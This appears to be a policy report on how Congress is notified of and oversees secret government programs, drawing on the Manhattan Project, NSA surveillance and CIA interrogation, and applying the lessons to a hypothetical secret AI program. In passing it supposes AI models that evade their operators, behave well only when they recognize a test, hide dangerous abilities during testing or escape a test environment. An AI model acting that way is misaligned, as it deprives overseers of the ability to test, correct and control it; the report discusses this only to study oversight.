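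The defense secretary can leave information out of these reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give the information to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee. Programs handled this way are called waived special access programs. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that has long tracked government secrecy, says eight members of Congress may learn of such a program. The statute lists the two Defense subcommittees separately, so read literally, it allows up to 12.

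The text of the waiver does not cover the 30-day notice. On a plain reading, the full committees should still learn that a waived program exists, even if only their leaders see the details. The Federation's account suggests the department reads the law more narrowly and tells only the leaders. That difference would matter a great deal for an AI program, because a member who knows a program exists can at least ask about its safety.

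For work under "alternative compensatory control measures", a slightly less formal kind of secret program, the secretary can skip the 30-day wait if waiting would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The secretary must then notify the defense committees within 10 days of starting.

A program's label can also determine who oversees it. In 2009, the House Intelligence Committee complained that the military was describing intelligence gathering as preparation for possible future operations. As a result, the intelligence committees often missed this work, and the defense committees could not be expected to oversee work outside their jurisdiction. The same could happen with an AI model that the Defense Department builds as military research and later uses mainly to analyze intelligence.

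### The Energy Department and other agencies

The Energy Department has three different reporting channels, depending on which of its offices runs a secret program.

The NNSA follows 50 U.S.C. 2426, *Congressional oversight of special access programs*. Its reports go to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees and contain much the same information as the Defense Department's. Its administrator can waive the 30-day wait as well as the contents of the reports, a power section 119 does not give the defense secretary. After a waiver, the information goes only to the committees' chairs and ranking members, and not to the chairs of the Energy and Water Development subcommittees, who write the agency's budget.

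The Department of Energy's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence belongs to the intelligence community, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022). The intelligence and Appropriations committees would be told about its most secret work.

The Office of Science would come under a third law, 50 U.S.C. 3348, which covers special access programs in most civilian agencies, including the Commerce Department. It requires them to notify congressional leaders, the authorizing and appropriations committees with jurisdiction over the agency, House Oversight, and Senate Homeland Security, and to wait 30 days before starting a program. For the Office of Science, the authorizing committees would be House Science, House Energy and Commerce, and Senate Energy. An agency head can waive parts of the regular reports but must still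 give the missing information to the same committees, so a waiver does little to limit how many people know.

The choice of laboratory can affect which committees have a right to notice. If the Department of Energy moved a secret AI program from the Office of Science's laboratory at Oak Ridge to the NNSA's at Los Alamos, and put the NNSA in charge, that right would pass from House Science and Senate Energy to the Armed Services committees.

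In 2022, Congress added *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* to the U.S. Code. It applies to secret programs that the other laws don't cover, including those "established at the direction of the President". Only the Speaker, the House minority leader and the Senate's majority and minority leaders receive notice. The program's managers must wait 30 days after notifying these leaders and cannot spend any money until they have briefed them. An AI program run directly by White House staff would probably come under this law. If they used an agency's laboratories, that agency might also have to report its part of the work.

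The table compares the channels. The larger numbers are approximate, since committees change size and some members sit on more than one.

| Channel | Members it could reach | Main committees it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intelligence activity | About 45, on the two intelligence committees | Armed Services; all civilian science, energy and commerce committees |
| Controlled access program at an intelligence agency | About 130, on Intelligence and Appropriations, plus four leaders | Armed Services; all civilian science, energy and commerce committees |
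| Covert action with limited notice | 8, or more if the president adds leaders | Every committee except Intelligence, whose other members get only a general description |
| Special access program at the Defense Department or NNSA | About 170, on Armed Services and Appropriations | Intelligence; all civilian science, energy and commerce committees |
| Waived special access program | 8 to 12 for Defense; 8 for NNSA | All committees except Armed Services and Appropriations, whose other members may learn nothing |
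| Special access program at the Office of Science or Commerce Department | More than 200, on the committees with jurisdiction, Appropriations, House Oversight and Senate Homeland Security | Armed Services and Intelligence |
| Secret program that no other law covers | 4 | Every committee |
| Gang of Four briefing (custom, not statute) | 4 | Every committee except Intelligence, whose other members may learn nothing |

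### What members can do with a briefing

A member who is briefed may still be unable to act on the information. Some of the obstacles come from law or chamber rules, but others are only custom.

In 2006, Representative Jane Harman complained that the Gang of Eight could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss a briefing with committee colleagues, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. But the same article quotes a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, which found that arguably no statute prevented the leaders of the intelligence committees from telling their own members. Some leaders had done so after Gang of Four briefings. The sponsors of the 1980 law had also expected the eight to decide when to inform the full committees, under procedures the committees would write, but the Congressional Research Service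 found no sign of such procedures in the committees' rules. Members said the executive branch had insisted on the procedures in use.

The leaders therefore have more freedom than they usually exercise. A chair who learned that an NSA model had tried to evade its operators could probably tell the rest of the committee, though the administration might respond by saying less next time. The chair would have less freedom to tell the public, because House members swear not to disclose classified information except as the House allows, and the ethics committees of both chambers can investigate leaks.

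Members would also need help to understand what they heard. Someone with technical training might ask whether a safety test could catch a model that behaved well only because it recognized the test. A party leader or a committee chair might not think to ask, and there are firm limits on the staff who could help:

- **House members** may each have two personal aides with security clearances. Neither can have access to "sensitive compartmented information", the category that covers much of the most closely held intelligence.
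- **Senators** may also have two, and members of certain committees get a third. Those panels include Armed Services and Homeland Security but not Commerce or Energy. Party leaders can make exceptions.
- **Committee staff** need the chair to request their clearances. A ranking member who wanted to hire a cleared AI specialist would therefore need the cooperation of the other party's chair.

A congressional aide with a security clearance still needs separate permission to see each special access program. An older edition of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5205.07* normally gave access to waived programs only to the chairs, ranking members and staff directors of the defense and intelligence committees. It also kept all papers on these programs in the department's custody. Under such a rule, a committee could not give a model's test results to its own AI expert unless the department agreed.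 Section 119 did not require these limits. They were department policies, which Congress could override by statute. The department issued a new edition of the directive in September 2024.

Even members who understood a problem could not veto the program. They could object to the president, press the agency to change its plans or try to cut the program's funding, which would be their strongest lever over a project as expensive as building frontier models. But the few who knew about a waived program would have to persuade colleagues to cut its budget without telling them why.

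### How could civilian committees oversee work they cannot see?

The House Science, House Energy and Commerce, and Senate Commerce committees would have a right to be told about a secret program only if it belonged to a civilian agency within their jurisdiction. For a program at the Defense Department, the NNSA or an intelligence agency, they would have to depend on other committees.

Members of House Science could ask for access. House Armed Services' rules open its classified material to any House member who requests it and has a need to know. House Intelligence is stricter: its chair decides after consulting the ranking member, and can refuse, offer only a briefing, or forbid notes and staff. The executive branch can also ask the committee to limit access. A request would be most useful for a program the government acknowledges, because House Science would not know what to ask for if the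 program's existence were secret.

Section 3091 also requires each intelligence committee to alert "any appropriate committee" of its chamber to intelligence matters that need that committee's attention. If an NSA model developed a dangerous ability that commercial models might soon share, House Intelligence would have good reason to warn the House Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. But it would first have to recognize the danger, and it is not guaranteed to have a member from either committee to help.

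The civilian committees could also legislate without seeing the program. House Science could write a public bill requiring every federal agency to test its most capable models before using them and to send results from secret programs to the committees that already had access. Armed Services and Intelligence would probably claim jurisdiction over parts of the bill. If it passed, House Science would have to rely on those committees to find out whether the secret programs complied.

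## What happened when only a few members were briefed?

The laws on secret programs let an administration tell very few people in Congress about them. Three programs that are now largely public show how that has worked: the Manhattan Project, the NSA's warrantless surveillance after September 11, 2001, and the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. There were no congressional notification laws during the Manhattan Project, but there were during the other two.

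### The Manhattan Project

The Army ran the atomic bomb project for about a year and a half before officials asked congressional leaders to fund it. Until then they used money that Congress had appropriated for other things. When the project's estimated cost was still about $400 million, $85 million had come from the Army Corps of Engineers' construction funds, according to a wartime report published by the National Security Archive.

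In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime research, met Speaker Sam Rayburn and other House leaders to discuss the Manhattan Project. Stimson met a few senators in June. Only seven or eight legislators knew about the project, according to Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. One senator got a phone call an hour before the meeting, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going.

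The leaders could have refused the money, but they agreed to the officials' request to hide it and discourage questions. They put $800 million, about two-fifths of the project's final cost, in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson found no sign that anyone asked about it on the floor. The leaders also lacked the background to question the project themselves. Rayburn had never heard of Bush, and Senator Elmer Thomas had never heard the word "fission".

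Other members noticed signs of the project, but the War Department deflected their questions. In 1943, Harry Truman's Senate committee on the war effort began asking about the project's plants. Stimson asked Truman to leave the matter alone, and Truman agreed. The department also refused to let the committee visit the site near Pasco, Washington.

By February 1945 the project employed 120,000 people, and members were hearing rumors of waste from constituents. Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), written by the department's second-ranking official, describes a closed session with a House appropriations subcommittee. He told its members that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several other questions, and they raised no objection.

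Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on another appropriations subcommittee, was harder to satisfy and threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled that he and Stimson spent an afternoon drafting a letter to stop Engel from denouncing it in a floor speech. Patterson proposed showing Engel what the department had spent on land, housing and roads, which would answer the complaints about waste without revealing the project's purpose. Engel and a few colleagues finally visited the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee in the spring of 1945.

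The surviving accounts of these exchanges are mostly about money and secrecy. In 1942 the physicists had worried that a bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, but calculated that it would not. Neither Edmondson nor Patterson mentions anyone telling Congress about that risk. Patterson told Engel's group that he did not know the nature of the project himself.

Truman had led the Senate's best-known inquiry into war spending without learning that one of the largest war projects was building an atomic bomb. He became president in April 1945 and got his first full briefing on the bomb on April 25. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the briefing lasted no more than 45 minutes, and Groves was relieved that Truman showed no concern about the cost.

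Most of Congress learned about the bomb when the public did, from an announcement the White House released on August 6, 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima. The announcement, which Truman had approved in a handwritten reply to Stimson's message of July 30, put the cost at $2 billion. The secrecy had left so few records in Congress that Senator Thomas later wrote to Groves for help compiling *The Legislative History of the Atomic Bomb Development*.

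### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept calls and emails between people in the United States and people abroad if one of them had suspected links to al Qaeda. The NSA also collected records of phone calls and emails in bulk. It did both without orders from the court that normally approves such surveillance.

Three weeks later, officials briefed the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. The chair and ranking member of the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee attended one later briefing. The best public account of who knew what is *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014). Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became the Senate intelligence committee's vice chairman in January 2003. People who worked for him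 wrote the review, so it presents his side of the disputes.

Rockefeller attended a briefing on July 17, 2003, and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day, but Cheney never replied. In the letter, Rockefeller said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or lawyers, so he could not endorse the program or fully evaluate it. He wrote the letter by hand because, according to the journalist James Risen, officials told him he had to write it himself.

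Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, later rejected the idea that Rockefeller had been helpless. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Roberts said he was puzzled by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had voiced deep concerns at the time. The letter is good evidence that Rockefeller had doubts in 2003, but weaker evidence that he had no options, since arguably no statute stopped him from telling the rest of his committee.

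The secrecy affected the committees' other work. In 2002 the two intelligence committees jointly investigated the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks, including the NSA's part in it. General Michael Hayden, the agency's director, told them in public that October that he needed them to find out where Americans wanted the line between security and liberty. Of the committees' 35 members, 31 did not know that the NSA had moved that line a year earlier. Their final report criticized the agency for having been too cautious before the attacks about collecting intelligence on activities inside the United States. Most of the members who approved the report did not know that the agency had since become much less cautious. In 2005 the Senate committee held three hearings on renewing surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and most of its members still did not know about the program.

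The Justice Department raised the strongest challenge to the program before it became public. In March 2004, James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify part of it as legal, and senior officials prepared to resign. The White House called in the full Gang of Eight for the first time. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, Hayden decided the next day to keep the program going partly because the members he had briefed supported it. The government has not released a record of what they said. Bush withdrew authority for the bulk collection of internet records on March 19, and the department later got the court's approval for a replacement.

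The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005. The administration cited its briefings as evidence that Congress had backed the program, but several of the Democrats it had briefed denied ever approving it, as CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* reported. A briefing can therefore help an administration defend a program politically even when the members present can do little with the information.

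All members of the Senate committee got access to information about the program in May 2006, more than four years after it began, but they continued to dispute how much they could see. Only three aides had access, and the Democrats' lawyer was not one of them. In 2008, Congress passed a law that set new rules for such surveillance. The law also tightened the language that made the statutes the only legal basis for this surveillance, because the administration had argued that the earlier language did not rule out its program.

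### CIA detention and interrogation

The CIA took custody of Abu Zubaydah, the first detainee in its program, in March 2002. On August 1 the Justice Department approved harsh methods for questioning him, including waterboarding, and the CIA began using them. No member of the Senate Intelligence Committee knew about the methods.

The CIA briefed the chair and ranking member of the House Intelligence Committee on September 4 and their Senate counterparts on September 27. Someone at the House briefing questioned whether the methods were legal, and the CIA deleted that from its record of the meeting, according to the Senate committee's 2014 report. Bob Graham, the Senate chairman, asked several times for more information. CIA officials discussed in emails how to get "off the hook on the cheap" and did not answer him before he left the committee.

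The committee's new leaders got a few more briefings in 2003 and 2004, but nobody can now be sure how many. A later CIA memorandum describes one in September 2003, but Adler and colleagues found records only of the preparations for it, and the two senior aides listed as present did not remember it. The CIA's list for a July 2004 briefing names an aide who had already left the job. When an agency briefs only a handful of people and keeps the only notes, neither side can easily prove afterwards what was said.

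The limits also kept committee members from sharing information with each other. In June 2004, Roberts and Rockefeller received a critical report by the CIA's inspector general on condition that they not show it to other members. Senator Carl Levin, who sat on the same committee, repeatedly asked for a Justice Department memo approving specific methods, without knowing that a copy was attached to the report his chairman had received.

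From early 2005, Rockefeller pressed for a full investigation. A senior CIA official briefed him that March and, when he asked about videotapes of interrogations, did not reveal that any existed. Cheney opposed an investigation, and the committee's Republican majority refused to open one. On November 8, 2005, the Senate voted 55 to 43 against creating an independent commission. The CIA destroyed its tapes of two detainees' interrogations the next day. By then, enough senators knew something was wrong to force a vote, but they lacked a majority, so secrecy was only part of the problem.

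They were also late. By late 2004, most of the program's 119 detainees had entered CIA custody, and the harsh interrogations had ended for most of the 39 who underwent them.

As with the surveillance program, journalists informed most members before the government did. The Washington Post reported on the CIA's secret prisons in November 2005, and within about two months Congress passed Senator John McCain's limits on interrogation. Bush publicly acknowledged the CIA program on September 6, 2006. The CIA briefed the full Senate committee the same day, four years after it first briefed the committee's leaders.

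News that the CIA had destroyed the tapes led the committee to begin reviewing the agency's records in 2007. In December 2014 it published a long summary of the resulting study. The committee concluded that the harsh methods had not been effective at getting intelligence, and that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress, the White House and the Justice Department inaccurate information about them.

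The CIA disputed both conclusions. It admitted serious mistakes and some inaccurate statements but denied that it had systematically misled anyone. It also said detainees subjected to the methods had provided information that helped stop attacks. John Brennan, its director, said nobody could know whether the methods themselves had produced that information. Most of the committee's Republicans also rejected the study, partly because its investigators had relied on documents and not interviewed the officials involved.

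The argument about effectiveness may never be settled, but the evidence on how the CIA dealt with Congress is firmer because much of it comes from the agency's own emails and memos.

### The case for small briefings

The main argument for briefing only a few members is that a small group is less likely to leak. The Manhattan Project is the best evidence for this. Philip Wallach's book *Why Congress* (2023) counts members' secrecy about the project among Congress's finest moments, according to the newsletter PostModernConservative. But one of the briefed members apparently talked to a reporter, and Rayburn had to persuade the reporter not to publish.

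The project leaked even though Congress was left out. Officials opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). The most damaging disclosures came from scientists inside the project, such as Klaus Fuchs, who passed designs to the Soviet Union. The surveillance program also leaked from the executive branch. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had tipped off the Times. No one can say whether briefing 35 members instead of four would have exposed either program sooner, but in both cases many more people knew the secret in the executive branch than in Congress.

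Speed is a better reason for limiting the first briefing than for limiting later ones. In October 2001 the administration feared another attack within weeks, and assembling two full committees might have caused delay. That urgency does not explain why it was still briefing so few members in 2005. The CIA had even less need to hurry, because it began using the harsh methods a month before it told anyone in Congress and continued the program for years.

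Presidents also claim a constitutional power to decide who sees national security secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said this power comes mainly from the president's role as commander in chief. But the case was about a worker at a submarine base who was refused a security clearance, and it did not decide what a president may withhold from Congress. The claim also doesn't show that briefing only a few members is wise. President Bush had the same constitutional powers in 2001 as in May 2006, when the full Senate Intelligence Committee gained access to the surveillance program.

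Some senators have defended the limits on practical grounds. In 2007 the Senate committee approved a bill requiring agencies to give every member of the intelligence committees at least a summary of each activity, detailed enough to judge its legality, costs and benefits. Four Republicans, led by Christopher Bond, warned that the requirement would increase tension between the branches. Three of them also opposed a separate demand for details of the secret prisons, including their locations, because it could damage relations with foreign intelligence services. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the prisons' locations from most members, but a weaker one for withholding their existence.

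Briefing more members does not guarantee that they learn much. In September 2026, senators of both parties complained that a senior Pentagon official had been frustratingly opaque at a briefing on defense strategy (Mascaro and Finley, *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing on US defense*, 2026). The war with Iran was a major focus of the meeting (Roll Call, *Pentagon official's 'contemptuous' briefing sparks bipartisan ire*, 2026).

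But the senators could at least complain in public. Three months earlier, some had tried to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over its investigation of a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed more than 165 people (ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report on* (2026)). They could do that because the public knew about the strike. Rockefeller could not have proposed a similar penalty over the surveillance program in 2003 without telling colleagues what the penalty was for.

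### What would carry over to an AI program

A secret program to build advanced AI would last for years, as these programs did, and its managers would plan many of their important decisions months ahead, such as training a larger model or giving an existing one access to military networks. That would usually leave time to brief a full committee. A hurried call to a few leaders would be easier to justify in an emergency, such as a model escaping from its test environment.

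Rockefeller's complaint about expertise would apply even more to an AI program, because a model's safety tests are harder for a layman to judge than the surveillance program was. A committee chair without specialist help would have to accept program officials' account of the results. The CIA's briefings show why that is risky, because the officials describing the interrogation program were also trying to keep it going.

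Members could notice the Manhattan Project because it was so large. A large AI program would also need land, buildings and a great deal of electricity, and its buildings would be much harder to hide than its models' abilities. Members might hear about a new data center from constituents, as Engel's colleagues heard about the bomb plants. If they asked what it cost, they might get an answer like the one Patterson prepared for Engel, which gave construction costs but not the purpose.

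Other features of the Manhattan Project would not apply to an AI program. Congress trusted Stimson and Marshall in the middle of a world war, and wartime censorship restrained the press. Using the bomb also revealed the project, whereas an AI program could keep producing new models indefinitely, and the government could use them in secret for years.

The surveillance and interrogation programs also depended on legal opinions, which gave people inside the government a reason to object. Comey could refuse to certify a program he thought unlawful, and the CIA's inspector general could investigate whether interrogators had broken the rules. But using an AI model that had failed a safety test might not break any law. Unless Congress had required someone to approve the model before its use, no official could withhold approval as Comey did.

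## Does dividing oversight among many committees weaken it?

An open program can have so many overseers that no committee takes charge of it, while a secret program may have too few. Oversight is fragmented when several committees share responsibility for one agency or program and none has full authority or information. The usual example is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002 by combining 22 existing agencies and offices. Many of the committees that had overseen them kept their claims to jurisdiction.

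### Counting Homeland Security's overseers

The 9/11 Commission warned in its 2004 report that Americans would not get the security they wanted under the existing rules for congressional oversight. By the commission's count, which it did not explain, leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees. One expert told the commission that this was perhaps the biggest obstacle to the department's development. The commission recommended that each chamber choose one permanent committee as the department's main overseer. Both chambers later named a homeland security committee but left much of the jurisdiction with other committees.

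Later counts vary. The Heritage Foundation's *For Homeland Security, It's Bureaucracy as Usual* put the number at 108 in 2012, up from 86 in 2003. The Sunnylands-Aspen Institute Task Force's *Task Force Report on Streamlining and Consolidating Congressional Oversight* (2013) cited data from the department's legislative affairs office and said that more than 100 committees and subcommittees had claimed jurisdiction in the Congress of 2011–12. But a newspaper advertisement by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014), a partner in the task force, gave 92 committees and subcommittees for the same Congress, plus 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups. The task force's total therefore seems to include bodies that are not committees. By the Annenberg figure, the number of committees and subcommittees with jurisdiction had risen by only four since 2004.

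All these counts include subcommittees as separate overseers, so one committee with five subcommittees can add six to the total. They also count a panel that held a single hearing the same as the one that writes the department's budget. Congress has had trouble with such counts too. Clinton, Lewis and Selin recount in *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014) that a joint committee on congressional reform used three methods in 1993 to work out which committees oversaw which agencies. The committee phoned the agencies' legislative offices, checked where officials had testified, and reviewed bills that had gone to several committees.

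### What the burden does and doesn't measure

The department spent a lot of time answering Congress. Its officials took part in 289 formal hearings and more than 4,300 briefings and other meetings in 2011–12, according to the Sunnylands-Aspen Institute Task Force. In 2009, answering questions from Congress took the equivalent of 66 years of one person's work and cost about $10 million, according to an Associated Press report that the task force cites. An internal department analysis estimated that preparing for one hearing took a month of staff time.

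These figures measure the burden of oversight on the department, but not what Congress learned or changed. They also came largely from the department, which had reason to want fewer questions. The burden was small for an organization of its size. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), one part of the department, had about 61,000 employees, and 66 work-years is about 0.1 percent of that. But the average understates the burden on senior officials and technical experts, who did much of the preparation.

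A light burden on a department isn't proof of good oversight, as the Department of Veterans Affairs shows. The task force used a comparison with Homeland Security from the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization. In 2007 and 2008, Veterans Affairs officials testified at half as many hearings as Homeland Security officials, before only two committees, and gave less than a tenth as many briefings. Yet having two main overseers did not prevent the 2014 scandal over waits for care at veterans' hospitals.

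The task force had better evidence that fragmentation harmed legislation. In the Department of Homeland Security's first ten years, Congress never passed a comprehensive authorization bill for it. Thad Allen, a former commandant of the Coast Guard, said he got no authorization act in his four years in charge because the bill had to go to so many committees. In 2012 four House committees had competing cybersecurity bills, none of which became law. The Homeland Security Committee's bill would have given regulatory authority to the department, and the other three would have put it elsewhere.

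Former Senator Bob Graham described a similar dispute over dangerous pathogens. The federal government had a list of 75 biological threats, though experts thought only a dozen or so needed close attention. Committees could not agree which agency should set the priorities, and Graham said each wanted the job to go to an agency it oversaw.

Disagreements over privacy, as well as fragmented committee jurisdiction, held up the cybersecurity bills. Congress still passed a major cybersecurity law in December 2015 without merging any committees.

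### Do more committees mean less influence?

Michael Chertoff, homeland security secretary from 2005 to 2009, told the task force that when committees gave the department conflicting instructions, it could ignore them all and do what it wanted. Clinton and colleagues tested whether something similar happens across the government by surveying 6,690 federal executives and program managers in 2007 and 2008. About a third, from 128 agencies and bureaus, answered at least some of the questions.

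The executives rated how much influence the White House, congressional committees and other groups had over their agency's policy decisions. The researchers subtracted each executive's rating for the committees from the rating for the White House, which gave a score from −4 (Congress dominates completely) to +4 (the White House dominates completely). The executives also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, choosing from six ranges between "0" and "9+". The most common answer was three or four.

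Agencies overseen by more committees reported more White House influence relative to Congress. Each step up in the number of committees, such as from "1–2" to "3–4", was associated with a 0.22-point increase in the score for relative White House influence, or nearly a third of a standard deviation. The difference between no committees and nine or more was about as large as the difference between an agency where both branches had "a good bit" of influence and one where the president had "a good bit" but Congress had only "some".

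These estimates account for other differences among agencies, including how many policy areas they covered, their ideology and whether they mattered to President Bush's agenda. But the main estimate has a standard error of 0.11, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to twice as large. Comparing executives within the same agency gives a smaller rise of about 0.07 points per step.

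Causation could also run the other way, with committees rushing to oversee agencies that the White House was taking over. The researchers found little sign of this. Committees were no more active where executives said White House involvement was growing.

It is less clear why Congress was weaker where more committees were involved. One possible reason is that the committees disagreed. The researchers compared the politics of 30 agencies with those of their committees, using voting records for committee members and survey answers for career officials. For 25 of the agencies, at least one committee was more liberal than the agency's career executives and at least one was more conservative, so an agency in trouble with one committee could often find a sympathetic one. But the number of committees still predicted a weaker Congress after the researchers accounted for how far apart the committees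 were politically, while that distance had no clear effect. They called this result speculative because the data were limited.

The survey is also limited because it measured opinions about influence over policy, not whether committees found waste or danger. A committee could uncover a serious fault and still have little say over the agency's general direction. The survey also covered only one Congress, in which Democrats controlled both chambers during a Republican president's last two years in office, so the results may be a poorer guide to a Congress controlled by the president's own party.

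### Why committees may leave the work to each other

Committees can oversee an agency badly even if they all want the same thing from it. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, shows this with a mathematical model of two committees and one agency. The committees can see what the agency's project cost, but not whether a high cost means that the job was hard or that the agency made little effort to save money.

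Either committee can pay for an audit, which may reveal how hard the job was. Both committees then learn the result, and each decides separately how to reward or punish the agency, for instance with favors or a hostile hearing.

Call the cost of the audit C and its benefit to each committee X. The committee that does the audit also gets a private benefit Z, such as publicity. If audits always work, a committee will pay for one only when C is less than X + Z. But the two committees together gain 2X + Z. An audit is therefore worth doing, but neither committee does it, when

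X + Z < C < 2X + Z.

One committee will do the audit anyway if it costs less than this, and the audit isn't worth doing if it costs more. The model therefore implies that Congress neglects oversight when monitoring is fairly expensive, not that it always does.

Two obvious remedies can make the problem worse. More reliable audits increase what a committee gains from the other's audits without doing its own, which widens the range of audit costs at which committees do too little. Making oversight a larger part of each committee's work has the same effect. In some cases, better audits leave the committees worse off overall because one of them stops auditing. Gailmard suggests that party leaders or long-term bargains between committees might help. But Clinton and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the White House with the majority party instead of with the committees, which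 suggests that party leaders had not solved the problem in 2007 and 2008.

In the model, dividing oversight also has a drawback when no audit succeeds. An agency with an easy job can pretend that it is hard. To make pretending less rewarding, a committee demands less effort from agencies that report hard jobs. When two committees do this separately, they lower their demands further than a single committee would. This problem disappears if an audit reveals how hard the job is.

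As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose monitoring an AI program takes 3 units of effort and the result is worth 8 units to Congress as a whole, but only 2 to each of four committees. Each committee would spend 3 units to gain 2, so none monitors the program, and Congress misses a net gain of 5. If publicity were worth more than 1 additional unit to one of the committees, that committee would do the work alone. A single committee that valued the result at the full 8 would also do the work.

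Merging the four committees wouldn't necessarily create a committee that cared that much. Loretta Sanchez, a Democratic member of the House Homeland Security Committee, told the Sunnylands-Aspen Institute Task Force that senior members had gradually left the committee and many first-term members had replaced them. The task force noted that voters do little to reward members for leading such a committee, because better security benefits the whole country rather than a specific district. If the members of a merged committee still valued monitoring at 2, they would do no more of it than the original four committees.

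Secrecy would change these incentives. A committee gets little publicity from a finding it can't discuss, so Z would be close to zero. In the model, committees also share what they learn, but access limits in a classified program might prevent this. Committees that couldn't see each other's findings would have less reason to wait for another committee to do the work, but each would have to pay for its own audit.

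### Police patrols and fire alarms

Gailmard's model best fits "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress searches for problems itself. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) argues that members who want to be reelected prefer "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems. Congress can set up fire alarms by giving citizens and interest groups access to information, the right to challenge an agency in court, and help in organizing, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

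Having many committees can make fire alarms more effective, because a laboratory employee whose warning one chair ignores can take it to another. But someone in Congress still has to respond. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that political scientists know much less about when individual legislators decide to step in than about the procedures that alert them.

Fire alarms also work only when outsiders know about a problem. Gailmard suggests that the model and the fire alarm theory can both be right if the model applies to information that interest groups lack. An AI program's unpublished safety tests would be this kind of information even if the program itself were public. Scientists might complain that the program had taken their funding, but they could not report a failed test they didn't know about. Congress would have to look for such failures itself or require the program to disclose them.

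### The case for overlap

In 2011 Lamar Smith, then chair of the House Judiciary Committee, defended the oversight of Homeland Security as "purposeful redundancy". The idea is that one committee may notice what another misses.

If four committees each have an independent 30 percent chance of catching a serious fault in an AI program, the probability that all four miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. The chance that at least one catches it is therefore about 76 percent.

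That gain depends on the committees having separate sources. If all four rely on the same briefing, they will all miss any fault it leaves out, so their combined chance of finding the fault is still only 30 percent. If two committees share one source and the other two share another, the chance is 51 percent. For an AI program, one committee might use an inspector general's audit while another interviewed the engineers who ran the tests. Four committees that all heard from the program's director would mostly repeat the same check.

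The calculation also assumes that all four committees do the work, and the incentives in Gailmard's model give some reason to doubt this.

Another argument for overlap is that an agency can win over one committee more easily than several. Supporters of consolidation often want a committee that will help the agency. According to a statement to a panel of the House Rules Committee (2014), divided jurisdiction kept Congress from giving Homeland Security the support that House Armed Services gives the Defense Department. The Sunnylands-Aspen Institute Task Force regretted that Homeland Security had no "champion" on its main committee. A champion can get an agency money and useful laws, but may be reluctant to publicize its failures. Members who had fought to bring an AI laboratory to their districts would have little reason to look for a safety problem that might close it.

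Another committee may also act when the committee with the best claim to a subject does not. The chair of House Science welcomed the Genesis Mission, but the House appropriators refused to fund its proposed new office. In 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee's majority declined to investigate the CIA's interrogation program, but Congress limited interrogation methods that year through defense bills, which other committees controlled. The appropriators and defense committees could use their own powers without the other committee's agreement.

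A committee with a weak claim to jurisdiction may be unable to get an agency's officials to testify. In November 2012 John Pistole, who ran the TSA, refused to testify before a House aviation subcommittee, saying it had no jurisdiction over his agency. Representative Bill Shuster, the incoming chair of the full Transportation Committee, conceded that the subcommittee had no direct jurisdiction but said the TSA needed to answer to the committee when the agency held up travelers. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general's office agreed to testify at the same hearing.

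### When is overlap worth the cost?

The arguments for and against overlap are partly about different tasks. Several committees can search for a fault separately, and only one has to find it. But passing a law to fix the fault usually requires agreement, and each additional committee with a claim to the bill can delay it.

Overlap is therefore most useful when a problem might go unnoticed or a committee might ignore it. It works only if the committees have separate sources, enough staff to use them, and some power to act alone. A single lead committee is more useful when Congress already knows about a problem but can't agree on a bill, as with cybersecurity in 2012. It may also be better when monitoring takes a lot of resources and each committee has only a small stake in the result.

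An AI program could need both arrangements. Several committees with separate sources would be more likely to discover that a model had hidden a dangerous ability during testing. But if Congress then wanted to restrict the model's use by law, it would help if one committee could write the bill without waiting for the others.

Recent research suggests that either arrangement may achieve less than its supporters hope. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied hearings about improper payments, such as benefits paid to people who did not qualify for them. Using data from fiscal 2000 to 2021, they found that an agency's rate of improper payments fell in the years after its officials testified. But the average decline was about a tenth of the 1 percent annual reduction that the White House budget office has described as a success.

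Disagreement among committees is unlikely to explain such a small effect, since nearly everyone in Congress wants fewer improper payments. Ban and Hill did not test whether the number of committees mattered, and hearings on other subjects may work differently. But Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight has a significant effect on agencies, even though Congress is poorly designed for it.

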